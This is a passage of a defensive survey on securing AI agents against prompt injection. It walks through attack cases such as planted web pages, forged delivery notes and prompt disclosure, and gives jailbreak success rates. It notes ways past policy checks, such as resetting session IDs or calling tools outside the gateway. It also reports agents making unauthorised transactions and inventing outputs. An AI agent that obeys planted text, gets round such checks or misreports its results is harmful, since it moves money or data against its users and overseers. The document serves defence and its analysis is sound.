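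Unit 42 mainly blames insecure design and configuration in the application, while Microsoft and Check Point have found serious faults in the frameworks' own code. Other researchers focus on improving the model. *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI* (Nguyen and Husain, 2025) quotes the developers of AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, as writing that stopping stronger attacks will probably require models that are far better at telling instructions from data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against an automated attacker to make it more resistant, although OpenAI also monitors the model's tool use.

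### Nine attacks on two matching applications

In 2025, Unit 42 built the same investment assistant twice, once with CrewAI and once with AutoGen, using the same instructions, models and tools. An orchestration agent talked to the user and passed work to a news agent, which could search and read the web, and a stock agent, which could query a portfolio database, trade shares and run Python code. The researchers ran nine attack scenarios on both versions.

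| What the attacker wanted | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| The list of agents, their instructions and their tool schemas (three attacks) | Instructions that did not forbid disclosure |
| Pages on the internal network | A web reader that could open any address |
| Credential files | A code interpreter with access to a folder on the host |
| A cloud access token | A code interpreter that could reach the cloud provider's internal metadata service |
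| All users' transactions | A database tool open to SQL injection |
| One transaction belonging to another user | A lookup tool that did not check who owned the record |
| The user's conversation history | A planted web page, and a web reader that could send data to any site |

Unit 42 found that most of the weaknesses did not depend on the framework. To see another user's transaction, the attacker only had to ask for it by number. The model passed the number to the tool, and the tool returned the record. Such a request looks ordinary, so the only defense Unit 42 recommends against it is testing the tool for vulnerabilities, not stricter prompts or content filters.

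Unit 42 concluded that neither CrewAI nor AutoGen is inherently vulnerable, but its experiment can't establish that. Unit 42 put the same unsafe tools in both applications, so it could expect the same attacks to work in both. The result shows that a framework won't protect an application from an unsafe tool, but the experiment hardly tested the frameworks' own code. Check Point later found flaws in both frameworks.

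The application's developers also weren't responsible for every cause in the table. The web reader was CrewAI's own tool, which the researchers used in both versions. Unit 42 itself warns that most frameworks rely on container sandboxes whose default settings are often insufficient. If an application's developers accept an unsafe default, the framework's developers share the blame for choosing it.

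Unit 42 reports no success rates or numbers of runs, so its results show that the attacks are possible but not how often they succeed. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells some of the defences Unit 42 recommends.

### Why a model is not a security boundary

A security boundary is a point at which a system reliably stops people from doing what they have no permission to do. Microsoft argued in its account of the Semantic Kernel flaws that a language model cannot serve as one. The argument has four premises:

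1. A model's job is to turn language into structured tool calls.
2. An attacker who gets text into the model's input may therefore influence the choice of tool and its arguments.
3. The framework and its tools act on those arguments, so the tools a developer exposes determine how much harm an attacker can do.
4. A boundary has to hold against someone who keeps trying, and a model's resistance only makes each attempt less likely to succeed.

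Microsoft concludes that developers must treat any argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it. This conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which Microsoft doesn't state. Without it, a model that nearly always refused could count as a security boundary.

The first premise understates the model's fault. Microsoft says the model behaves exactly as designed, but developers also train models to ignore planted instructions, and a model that obeys them has failed at that. This objection doesn't affect the conclusion, which requires only that models sometimes fail. Semantic Kernel provides good evidence for the third premise, since a search value could become code and a mistaken marking exposed a file function to the model. Microsoft was describing its own framework, so it had little incentive to exaggerate the framework's share of the blame. It also reported finding similar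 flaws in other widely used frameworks.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, reaches the same conclusion by treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before it runs. Neither source dismisses model-level defences. Microsoft recommends putting filters around the model and monitoring the machine that runs the agent, in case an attack gets past the filters.

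### Whether better models would change this

Models are improving, and a sufficiently resistant one might work as a boundary in practice. How resistant it would need to be depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a 1 percent success rate and 300 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. An attacker who can plant notes in the shop's delivery records could easily make 300 attempts.

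In OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77 to 0.21 percent. By the same formula, an attacker would need about 1,400 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success against Astra, compared with 78 against Sol. With 300 attempts, an attacker would still have a 47 percent chance of success against Astra.

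These calculations are only a guide. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the percentages measure successful attacks in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. Results for an older model also show that the assumption of independence is unrealistic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test with very strong attacks, run by the security company Gray Swan. The table compares the test's results with the rates that independent attempts would produce.

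| Attempts | Success rate if attempts were independent | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the risk here, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In an extreme case, an attack might always work in one scenario out of 20 and never in the other 19. The average success rate would then be 5 percent whether the attacker tried once or 300 times. Defenders can also lower the risk by noticing failed attempts and blocking the attacker.

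The formula can underestimate the risk when attackers learn from their failures. VentureBeat describes a test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo. The success rate of jailbreaks, attempts to get past a model's refusals, rose from 4.3 percent to 78.5 percent when the attack could continue over several turns. Someone planting text for an agent may get less feedback than someone talking to the model directly, but can still see whether a refund arrives. Attacks on different agents also aren't independent, because one successful text could mislead many agents at once if they use the same model and read the same web page.

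Gray Swan also tested the newer OpenAI models with 1,810 selected attacks, covering coding, computer use and other tools. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for Sol. The attacks came from competitions held by April 2026, months before Astra's release, so attacks designed for Astra might succeed more often. These rates may already be out of date, because there are newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, whose system card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

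An agent can also take a wrong action without an attacker. OpenAI gave its models workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, all of which could be completed safely. Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 6.8 percent, or 4.3 percent when its instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. For Sol, the rates were 38.0 and 7.4 percent. OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the rates in normal use should be lower. The results still show that a payment tool needs its own check even when there is no attack.

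A more resistant model that reduced successful injections eighteenfold could save the shop a lot of money. But no improvement in the model would have fixed AWS's harness or LangGraph's checkpoint store, because those attacks didn't require manipulating a model. A better model also wouldn't fix the transaction lookup in Unit 42's experiment, because only the tool could check who owned the record.

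### Two comparisons of agent designs

If frameworks are partly at fault, some might be safer than others. Nguyen and Husain tested this with a fictional university's information system, which they built in both AutoGen and CrewAI. They tried 13 attacks with five models on each framework, 130 tests in total. The agents rejected 34 of 65 attacks on AutoGen (52 percent) and 20 of 65 on CrewAI (31 percent). Across the two frameworks, each model rejected 10 to 12 of its 26 attacks.

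Nguyen and Husain attribute AutoGen's advantage to its handoffs. In AutoGen, an agent has to choose explicitly to transfer a task, and the next agent sees the whole conversation. CrewAI's manager may summarise the request, which could remove signs of an attack. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it separately, and the comparison has several weaknesses:

- The researchers worded 11 of the 13 attacks differently for the two frameworks.
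- They report no repeated runs, although a model's response can vary from one run to the next.
- Seven attacks only sought information about the agents and their tools, and another was a request for student data that the paper itself calls legitimate.
- An attack counted as rejected if the agent simply got stuck, and as successful if the agent tried a forbidden action that something else blocked.

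Grok 2 on CrewAI had the worst result, rejecting only two attacks. But according to the paper, the model invented the output in two of the 11 attacks counted as successful against it. In one, it presented the text "Hello world!" as a secret it had found.

In earlier tests by Triedman and colleagues with GPT-4o mini, a malicious web page succeeded at least twice as often on AutoGen as on CrewAI, so those tests don't support a general ranking in AutoGen's favour. Nguyen and Husain also recommend some models over others, but a difference of two tests in 26 is too small to justify that, and all five models are now old.

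*Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary function calling with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models. Attacks succeeded 73.5 percent of the time with function calling and 62.6 percent with MCP. MCP had a lower success rate for attacks on the surrounding software (57 percent, compared with 88 percent for function calling) but a higher one for attacks on the model (68 percent, compared with 59 percent).

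The researchers suggest that MCP contains software attacks better because tools run on separate servers, but gives attackers more text through which to influence the model. This tradeoff is useful to know when deciding where to run tools. The percentages are much less useful for judging an ordinary application's exposure, because some of the software attacks assumed that the attacker could intercept messages to the model or add tools to the registry.

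The results for multi-step attacks are also hard to interpret. On Microsoft's Azure cloud with function calling, the success rate rose from 35 percent for one-step attacks to 95 percent for five-step attacks. The paper's formula multiplies the probabilities of the steps, so a chain can't be more likely to succeed than its first step. The longer chains must therefore have started with more effective attacks, or the scoring counted chains as successful even when some steps had failed.

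A language model judged the outcomes, and people checked 300 of them, with good agreement. The paper gives conflicting success rates for simple attacks on function calling, 56 percent in one place and 45.3 percent in another. It also concludes that models with advanced reasoning are easier to exploit, but it does not class the two models with the highest attack success rates, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4.1, as reasoning models. Gasmi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two cloud providers and that newer defences may change the results.

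### What researchers have studied least

Research on agent security has concentrated on the model's input. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) screened 743 records and reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 56 (66 percent) covered flaws in how agents take in information, such as prompt injection. Only four (4.7 percent) covered the action layer, where an agent calls tools and runs code. The review found no dedicated method for detecting sandbox escapes.

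The 4.7 percent figure depends on how the review classified the papers. Its table cites nine works under action-layer flaws, which would be about 11 percent of the total. That is still a small share for the part of an agent that can move money or delete files. The review also ends before the 2026 disclosures, including CoreBreak and Check Point's audit, so the gap may have narrowed.

Hossain and colleagues think convenience explains much of the imbalance. A researcher can test a malicious prompt with only a model, but testing a dispatcher or sandbox requires a working agent with realistic tools. A count of papers can therefore make the model look like the main source of danger because it is the easiest part to study.

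### A division of responsibility

Whoever has the information and control needed for a check should perform it. The shop's developers should check who owns order A-1042, because the framework's developers can't know that. The framework's developers should check search filters that run as code inside the framework, since the shop's developers can't be expected to know about them. Dehghantanha assigns schemas, sandboxes and policies to the "operators" of an agent, but several organisations may share this work.

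| Who is responsible? | For what? | A case where this failed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Making the model resist planted text, and publishing how often repeated attacks succeed | Codex's main agent accepted a forged correction notice |
| The framework's developer | Verifying calls and approvals, handling arguments and saved state safely, and choosing safe defaults | Semantic Kernel evaluated a search value as code |
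| The application's developer | Choosing tools, limiting their permissions and checking each user's rights | Unit 42's assistant returned another user's transaction |
| Whoever runs the deployed agent | Installing updates, restricting network access and replacing exposed keys | Attackers exploited a Langflow flaw more than a year after its fix |

Some failures are the fault of more than one party. Google's Agent Development Kit should have compared each confirmation with the original call, but an attacker also needed write access to the session history, which the application's developer may control. A cloud provider that hosts the agent loop takes on the framework developer's duties and some of the operator's, so AWS could repair its harness without any action by customers.

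Vendors explicitly leave several duties to their customers. Microsoft makes customers responsible for investigating past exposure and turning on upload protections, and AWS makes them responsible for screening the input to their own code on AgentCore Runtime. With Strands, customers have to keep untrusted messages out of the conversation history, and Google leaves them to handle tools that run twice.

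Such duties are reasonable when the vendor states them clearly and only the customer has the necessary information. For example, only the shop can decide who may write to its history or how to recognise a duplicate refund. Documentation is a poor substitute for a safe default when the vendor could have prevented the problem for everyone. The vendors are therefore mostly responsible for risks such as Langflow's automatic login and the development assistant that Google's deployment command published.

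The shop's application is mainly at fault for the refund on A-2077, because only the shop could check whether the customer was entitled to it.

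## Rules, approvals and limits applied before a tool runs

The shop can verify a customer's entitlement with a policy check that runs after the model proposes a call and before the function runs. The check receives the tool's name, its arguments and the signed-in user's identity, then allows the call, refuses it or passes it to a person. The model takes no part in the decision, so a planted note that misleads the model does not affect the rule.

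### A refund rule for the shop

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example of a rule for a refund tool. It is in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, and lets one named user process refunds below 500 dollars. The shop wants to allow refunds only on the signed-in customer's own orders and only up to 100 dollars, so its version might be:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
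  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the shop's gateway>"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("customer_id") &&
  principal.getTag("customer_id") == context.input.customer_id &&
  context.input.amount <= 100
};
```

The `principal` is the signed-in user. Its tags come from the login token, which the model can't change. The model supplies the arguments in `context.input`, and the shop has to add a customer number to them for this rule to work. Cedar refuses any call that no rule permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. The shop could stop all refunds in an emergency by adding one `forbid` rule.

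Suppose customer C-17 is signed in and owns order A-1042, while order A-2077 belongs to customer C-52.

| Proposed refund | Customer number in the call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dollars on A-1042 | C-17 | Allow | Both conditions hold |
| 400 dollars on A-1042 | C-17 | Refuse | The amount is above 100 |
| 40 dollars on A-2077 | C-52 | Refuse | The number doesn't match the login |
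| 40 dollars on A-2077 | C-17 | Allow | The rule has no record of who owns A-2077 |

The last decision is wrong. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a Cedar rule for an AWS gateway can use the caller's identity and the tool's input, but nothing else about the call. The rule can compare two customer numbers but can't query the shop's database, so it can't detect when a misled model combines C-17's number with somebody else's order.

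The simplest fix is for the refund function to look up the order's owner itself, which also protects it against calls that arrive by another route. The shop could also run its own code at the gateway. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, describes interceptors that run custom code before or after each tool call.

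Cedar can only allow or refuse a call, so the 400-dollar refund fails even if a manager would have approved it. To send such calls to a manager, the shop needs extra code or a rule language that can require approval.

### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a rule system for tool calls. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids matching calls. The rule also specifies whether Progent responds to a refused call by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error so that the model can try something else. Progent applies `forbid` rules first and blocks calls that match no rule.

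Fixed rules are awkward for a general assistant, which may need to send email for one task and have no reason to do so for the next. Progent therefore has a language model write rules for each task and revise them as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The initial rules allow only a search for Alice's email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read emails and post to Slack.
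3. The agent finds the user's Slack name, and the model limits posts to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The planted text might also mislead the model that writes the rules, which would then propose permission to send email.

Progent handles the last step by comparing the old and new rules with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the new policy *P*′ allows nothing that the old one refused, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise *P*′ is an expansion and needs approval. Even if planted text misleads the language model, the set of allowed calls can't grow until someone approves the change.

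The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark where agents handle banking, travel, Slack and office tasks while reading planted instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent there, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on a second benchmark, ASB. The paper reports that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

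In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the results don't measure the guarantee about expansions. The improvement therefore came from the rules that the model wrote, which were usually narrow enough to exclude the attack. With the initial rules alone, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to 2.5 percent.

Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is now old. Progent also lowered the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4, a more resistant model, from 6.8 to 0.5 percent. Three kinds of attack designed to manipulate the rule updates raised the success rate only slightly.

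The Progent evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent can't prevent these, because the user did ask the agent to book a hotel. It also doesn't restrict what the agent writes in its answer to the user.

### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use rules with a trigger, a check and a response. Their main example asks the user to confirm a bank transfer unless the recipient is a family member. The shop could send large refunds to a person in the same way:

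```
rule @review_large_refund
trigger
  issue_refund
check
  amount_over_100
enforce
  user_inspection
end
```

A developer writes the check, `amount_over_100`, as a short Python function. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action, or have the model reconsider its plan instead of asking a person. Reconsidering is the weakest of these responses because the text that misled the model may still be in its input.

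AgentSpec intervenes only when a rule matches and otherwise lets the action run, so a developer who adds a payment tool and forgets to write a rule for it leaves the tool unprotected. Cedar and Progent instead block any action that no rule allows by default.

In tests with 25 kinds of risky programming request, AgentSpec caught over 90 percent of unsafe code, according to the paper. In the detailed results, the agent planned to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of those runs, or 79 percent. In two of the categories, the agent's code didn't contain the flaw the request had asked for. Without those two categories, the rate is 91 percent, which is probably the basis for the published figure.

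The researchers also tested an agent that controls a robot. Without AgentSpec, it carried out dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories, with a success rate of up to 79 percent. With AgentSpec's rules, it carried out none. Its completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. Evaluating a rule took a few milliseconds, compared with about 10 to 25 seconds for a whole run.

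The dangerous requests in these tests came from the user, not from planted text, so the results are not directly comparable with Progent's attack success rates. The researchers had also written the rules from the benchmark's risk descriptions, which is easier than anticipating unknown risks.

### Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore's Policy feature, generally available since March 3, 2026, runs Cedar rules like the shop's (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The developer attaches the rules to a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks each request against the rules outside the agent's code, so a security team can change a limit without changing the agent.

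Developers can also run Cedar checks inside the agent's own process. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes one for Strands. If the check can't identify the user, it blocks every tool, following the principle of fail-safe defaults.

| | Progent | AgentSpec | AgentCore policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a rule contain? | A tool, conditions on its arguments and a fallback | A trigger, a check and a response | A user, a tool, a gateway and conditions |
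| What happens if no rule matches? | The call fails | The call runs | The call fails |
| Where does the check run? | In the agent's process or a proxy | In LangChain's agent loop | At AWS's gateway |
| What effect did tests find? | Attack success on AgentDojo was 39.9% without Progent and 1.0% with it; on ASB, 70.3% and 3.9% | The robot carried out no dangerous tasks | AWS's documentation gives no test results |
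| What happened to ordinary tasks? | Little change | Completion fell from 58.62% to 54.26% | AWS's documentation gives no test results |

### Who writes the rules

The developer usually knows the shop's refund limit but may not know the policy language Cedar, so AWS lets administrators describe a rule in English and has a model translate it. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* tells them to name the user, the tool and a testable condition. A rule such as "Allow transfers when the amount is reasonable" doesn't give the model enough detail.

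According to its security blog, AWS then checks the draft rule in two stages. It first compares the rule with a schema generated from the tool descriptions, which catches references to tools or arguments that don't exist. It then turns the rule into a mathematical formula and analyses it. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, this analysis can identify rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy.

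Neither stage can show whether the rule matches what its author meant. In AWS's own refund example, the written requirement allows refunds of "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule requires an amount below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless because it makes the rule stricter than intended. The gap in the shop's rule is more serious, and a valid schema wouldn't reveal it either. The shop can find such errors by running test calls with known correct answers, like the four in the table.

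Wang and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's o1 model could write AgentSpec rules. For the code agent, the model's rules caught 87.26 percent of the risky cases. Some rules were too narrow. One was meant to protect important configuration files but covered only those in the examples the model had seen. Other rules were too broad. When asked to prevent spills, the model banned pouring altogether, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. The model's rules for self-driving cars prevented violations in five of eight traffic scenarios, while the hand-written rules did so in all eight.

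Rules that change during a task carry another risk. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that text planted in a tool result could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The solver's comparison addresses this risk if someone careful must approve expansions, but not in the automatic mode that the researchers used for their main tests. For refunds, the shop could avoid the problem with a fixed rule that no update can override, which Progent also supports.

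AWS offers a log-only mode, in which the gateway records whether a new rule would allow or block each call but doesn't enforce the rule. The shop could use this mode for a week of ordinary traffic to see whether the rule would block honest customers. This test would be less likely to expose a gap like the one for A-2077, because honest customers rarely ask for refunds on other people's orders.

### Calls that don't pass through the check

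A policy check has no effect on a call that bypasses it. AgentCore's rules cover requests that go through its gateway, so they don't apply to a function that the agent calls directly in its own process. Progent has the same limitation when it runs as a proxy, because it doesn't intercept calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's code, but this isn't always possible with a finished product.

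AWS's *Temporal policies* lists further gaps in AgentCore's rules about earlier actions in a session. The rules don't control requests between a gateway and its targets in different AWS accounts or regions. If a request passes through a company's own servers on the way, those servers must forward a token that links the request to the session.

The shop can protect itself against forgotten routes by giving the payment key only to the service behind the gateway. A call that bypasses the gateway then reaches the payment provider without valid credentials. If the agent's process also has a copy of the key, any code running in that process can skip the rule.

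### What an approval should cover

Rules work well for limits that the shop can state in advance. A person may be better at deciding whether a 400-dollar refund for a damaged cabinet is justified. The framework then has to make sure that the action it runs is the one the person approved, which means that an approval should specify:

- The tool. Permission to look up an order doesn't permit a refund.
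- The arguments. Approval of 40 dollars on A-1042 doesn't cover 400 dollars or order A-2077.
- The session and the user it belongs to, so that another customer's conversation can't use the approval.
- A single use within a limited time. Otherwise one decision could authorise the same payment repeatedly.
- The person who approved it, whose authority the application has to verify.

Google's Agent Development Kit lacked some of these checks, which is why it accepted forged confirmations.

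An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* covers most of the list. It allows an agent to sell shares only if a tool called `ApproveSale` returned approval in the same session, for the same stock and number of shares, within the past hour. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule requiring a new approval after each completed transfer. But agents can issue several calls at once, so the shop's code should mark an approval as used when it allows the refund, before the payment provider responds.

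In the share example, `ApproveSale` is itself a tool, and the agent may be the one that calls it. The rule is therefore reliable only if the tool gets the manager's answer independently of the model, such as through a separate page with its own login. If the tool accepts the model's statement that the manager has agreed, the agent can satisfy the rule without the manager's approval.

AWS also points out that its rules count events without checking whether different people caused them. A rule that requires two approvals would accept two from the same manager, so a company that wants two different people to approve a payment has to enforce that elsewhere.

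Long waits for approval also need planning, because AWS's session rules can look back no more than 24 hours, and adding or changing one ends every session in progress under the same set of rules. If the shop changed its refund rule overnight, a refund awaiting approval would have to start again in a new session. This is inconvenient, but safer than combining an old approval with a new rule.

### How well people review calls

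An approval step helps only if the reviewer notices when something is wrong. Reviewers who see many harmless requests may start approving every request without reading it, a problem often called approval fatigue.

AgentSpec's false alarms were unevenly distributed across categories. The researchers reviewed the 333 flagged programs themselves and judged 58 to be harmless. In four of the 25 categories, every flagged program was harmless. Someone who reviewed only those categories would soon have good reason to expect the next warning to be false.

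Designers can reduce the number of approval requests. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6 percent of rule updates were expansions that needed approval. The shop could automatically approve small refunds and refuse very large ones, and send only those in between to a manager. A refund that breaks a firm rule, such as a refund on another customer's order, shouldn't go to the manager, because a hurried manager might approve it.

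The attack success rate against Progent on AgentDojo fell to zero when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of them. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unrestricted payments or accept an attacker's address. The result indicates what perfect review could achieve, not how real users behave. AgentSpec's reviewers were researchers who analysed each program carefully, so their decisions are also little evidence of how a busy manager would decide.

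Reviewers also depend on what the approval prompt shows them. In Invariant Labs' test of Cursor, even a careful reviewer would not have seen the stolen key, because the expanded view hid it too.

The same can happen if a model writes the summary for the reviewer. After reading a false damage report, the shop's model might describe A-2077 as a broken lamp that qualifies for a refund. The application should therefore use ordinary code to build the approval prompt from the arguments that the function will receive, and show all of them. It could add the order's owner, price and earlier refunds from the shop's database, which would help the manager notice that the request doesn't match the shop's records.

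### Short-lived credentials and sandboxes

Some bad calls will pass both the rule and the reviewer, and the damage then depends on what the tool's credential allows. If the refund tool uses a permanent key for the shop's whole payment account, a thief can use that key until someone notices and replaces it. A narrower credential might allow one refund of up to 40 dollars on A-1042 and expire after five minutes, so a thief who found it in a log could do little with it.

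A narrow scope limits what a thief can do with a credential, while a short lifetime limits how long they can do it. A five-minute credential for the whole account would still leave time for many wrong refunds. Frequent renewal also achieves little if the attacker controls the process that requests new credentials. The service that issues credentials should therefore run outside the agent's process and apply the refund rule each time it issues one.

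This arrangement depends on the payment provider. If the provider offers only keys for the whole account, the shop can put its own small service in front of the provider. That service would hold the key, accept narrow requests from the agent and reject everything else.

Sandboxes apply similar limits to code. AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* notes that most systems for running scripts give a script all the permissions of the environment it runs in. AWS's alternative, Rex, uses a small language with no built-in access to files or the rest of the machine. A script can reach the machine only through operations Rex provides, and Rex checks each one against a Cedar rule. A script for reading logs could then be allowed to read one directory and nothing more.

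Rex starts with no access and adds what a task needs, whereas Semantic Kernel's failed filter started with Python and tried to remove whatever was dangerous. Rex's approach suits routine maintenance better than data analysis, where a model may need a full programming language and its libraries. A container or virtual machine is more practical for data analysis, as long as the developer keeps valuable data and keys out of it and restricts its network access.

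### Separating applications in IsolateGPT

Shadowing works because tools from different companies share one model's input. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) separates applications roughly as a web browser separates sites.

A central program, called the hub, receives the user's request and selects the application to handle it. Each application runs in its own process, called a spoke, with its own language model and memory. Ordinary code carries messages between the hub and the spokes. If a spoke needs another application, it sends a request to the hub. The request and the reply must each follow a fixed format, and the user must approve both.

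In one demonstration, a user compared fares from two ride services, and one service's description contained an instruction for the model to add 10 dollars to the other's fare. An ordinary agent gave the user the false fare. IsolateGPT confined the instruction's effect to the spoke of the application that contained it, so the other fare stayed correct.

The researchers also ran 1,598 attacks on IsolateGPT and on a version without isolation, both using GPT-4. The attacks tried to take over an application, steal its data or steal data stored by the system. They succeeded 20.2 percent of the time on the version without isolation. On IsolateGPT, 7.6 percent reached a permission request and could succeed only if the user agreed.

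All of those requests included a warning. Before any application runs, the hub plans which ones the user's request should need, and it adds a warning when a spoke requests something outside the plan. An application can't easily influence this warning, so it is more reliable than a message the application writes. The researchers discussed user fatigue but didn't test how people respond to the warnings, so the true success rate could be between zero and 7.6 percent.

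Isolation had moderate drawbacks. IsolateGPT gave correct answers as often as the ordinary version in tests that used applications, but it was slower, by less than 30 percent for about three-quarters of requests. Users also have to repeat some information, because an application needs permission to read what they told another one.

IsolateGPT doesn't protect an application from hostile text that the application itself reads. An attacker's email could still mislead the email application, although that application would need permission to reach the user's cloud files. IsolateGPT also failed to stop one of Li and colleagues' companion tools. Separation is most useful when the boundary matches a difference in trust, such as the one between the courier's tools and the shop's payments.

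### Permitted calls that combine into harm

Every refund in a series may satisfy the shop's 100-dollar limit even though the series as a whole is fraudulent. A rule that examines one call at a time can't prevent this, because it has no information about:

- what the agent did earlier, such as the amount it has already refunded;
- what other calls are running at the same moment;
- what the same customer is doing in another session;
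- where the value of an argument came from.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), another repost from AWS, gives examples of agents going wrong without an attacker, even though each call would pass a rule that checks it alone. One agent looks up an account and then sends money to a different account number it made up. Another keeps trading until its total risk is far above the limit. A third approves an insurance claim and denies it seconds later.

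AWS's answer is Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier events in a session. For instance, a rule can require an earlier step, limit the number of calls or cap a running total. Dogwood could close the gap in the shop's refund rule by having the gateway allow a refund only if `look_up_order` had already returned the same order number and customer number. A lookup of A-2077 would return customer number C-52, so the refund request with C-17 would fail. The gateway records these results itself, so a false statement in the model's input can't change them.

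Running totals are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 limit that requests three $2,000 transfers at the same time. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and the gateway allows all three. Changing one word in the rule, so that it adds up requests instead, makes the gateway refuse the third.

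AWS's limits also apply only within a session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. A customer who could choose that ID could reset the total by starting a session with a new one. AWS therefore warns developers not to rely on these limits against a determined caller. The shop's server should set the ID, and the shop should keep each customer's refund total in its own database so that the total covers every session and agent.

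To apply these rules, the gateway has to store a history of tool calls, which may contain private data, and decisions can take longer as the history grows. AWS's tools for analysing Cedar rules don't work on the parts that refer to earlier events, so developers depend more on testing. InfoQ adds that the open-source version of Dogwood is for experiments and that anyone who builds a production system on it needs an event log they can trust.

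Even a complete history of calls may contain nothing suspicious. Suppose a delivery note falsely states that C-17's lamp arrived broken. The agent looks up the customer's own order, finds the note and issues a refund of 40 dollars. The customer, the order, the amount and the sequence of calls are all permitted. The refund is wrong because the agent relied on a claim from someone who had no authority to make it. A rule could catch this only if the system tracked where the claim came from.

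## Separating the choice of actions from untrusted data

The false damage report gets through because the rules check the refund but not the text that led the agent to propose it. Other designs control what a model has read before it chooses an action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind these designs, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. A consequential action is one that can harm the system or the world around it, such as a payment. The agent may still summarise the text, classify it or copy a number out of it.

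An attacker can target an agent's control flow or its data flow. Control flow is which tools run and in what order. Data flow is the movement of values between steps, such as an account number copied from an email into a payment. A design that completely protects control flow can still let an attacker change the data.

Suppose the bookkeeper tells the agent to pay the invoice that Northlight, the shop's lamp supplier, emailed today. The agent can read email, send email, look up suppliers in the shop's own records and make payments. An attacker has altered the email so that it gives the attacker's account number and contains an instruction to send the shop's customer list to a stranger. In an ordinary loop, the model reads the altered email and then chooses the next tool. Sending the list would change the control flow, and paying the wrong account would change the data flow.

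### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who come from ETH Zurich, Google, IBM, Invariant Labs and other organisations, describe six patterns.

With an **action selector**, the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never sees the results. A support chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. Because the model never reads email, text in an email can't mislead it, but it also can't do a task that requires reading one, such as paying Northlight's invoice.

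With **plan-then-execute**, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. The bookkeeper's request becomes "read the email, then pay". The plan doesn't include sending an email, so the instruction about the customer list fails. However, the attacker can still supply the account number for the payment. Even a short plan can be dangerous if its tools are broad. If an assistant's plan is only to find and move files, planted text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

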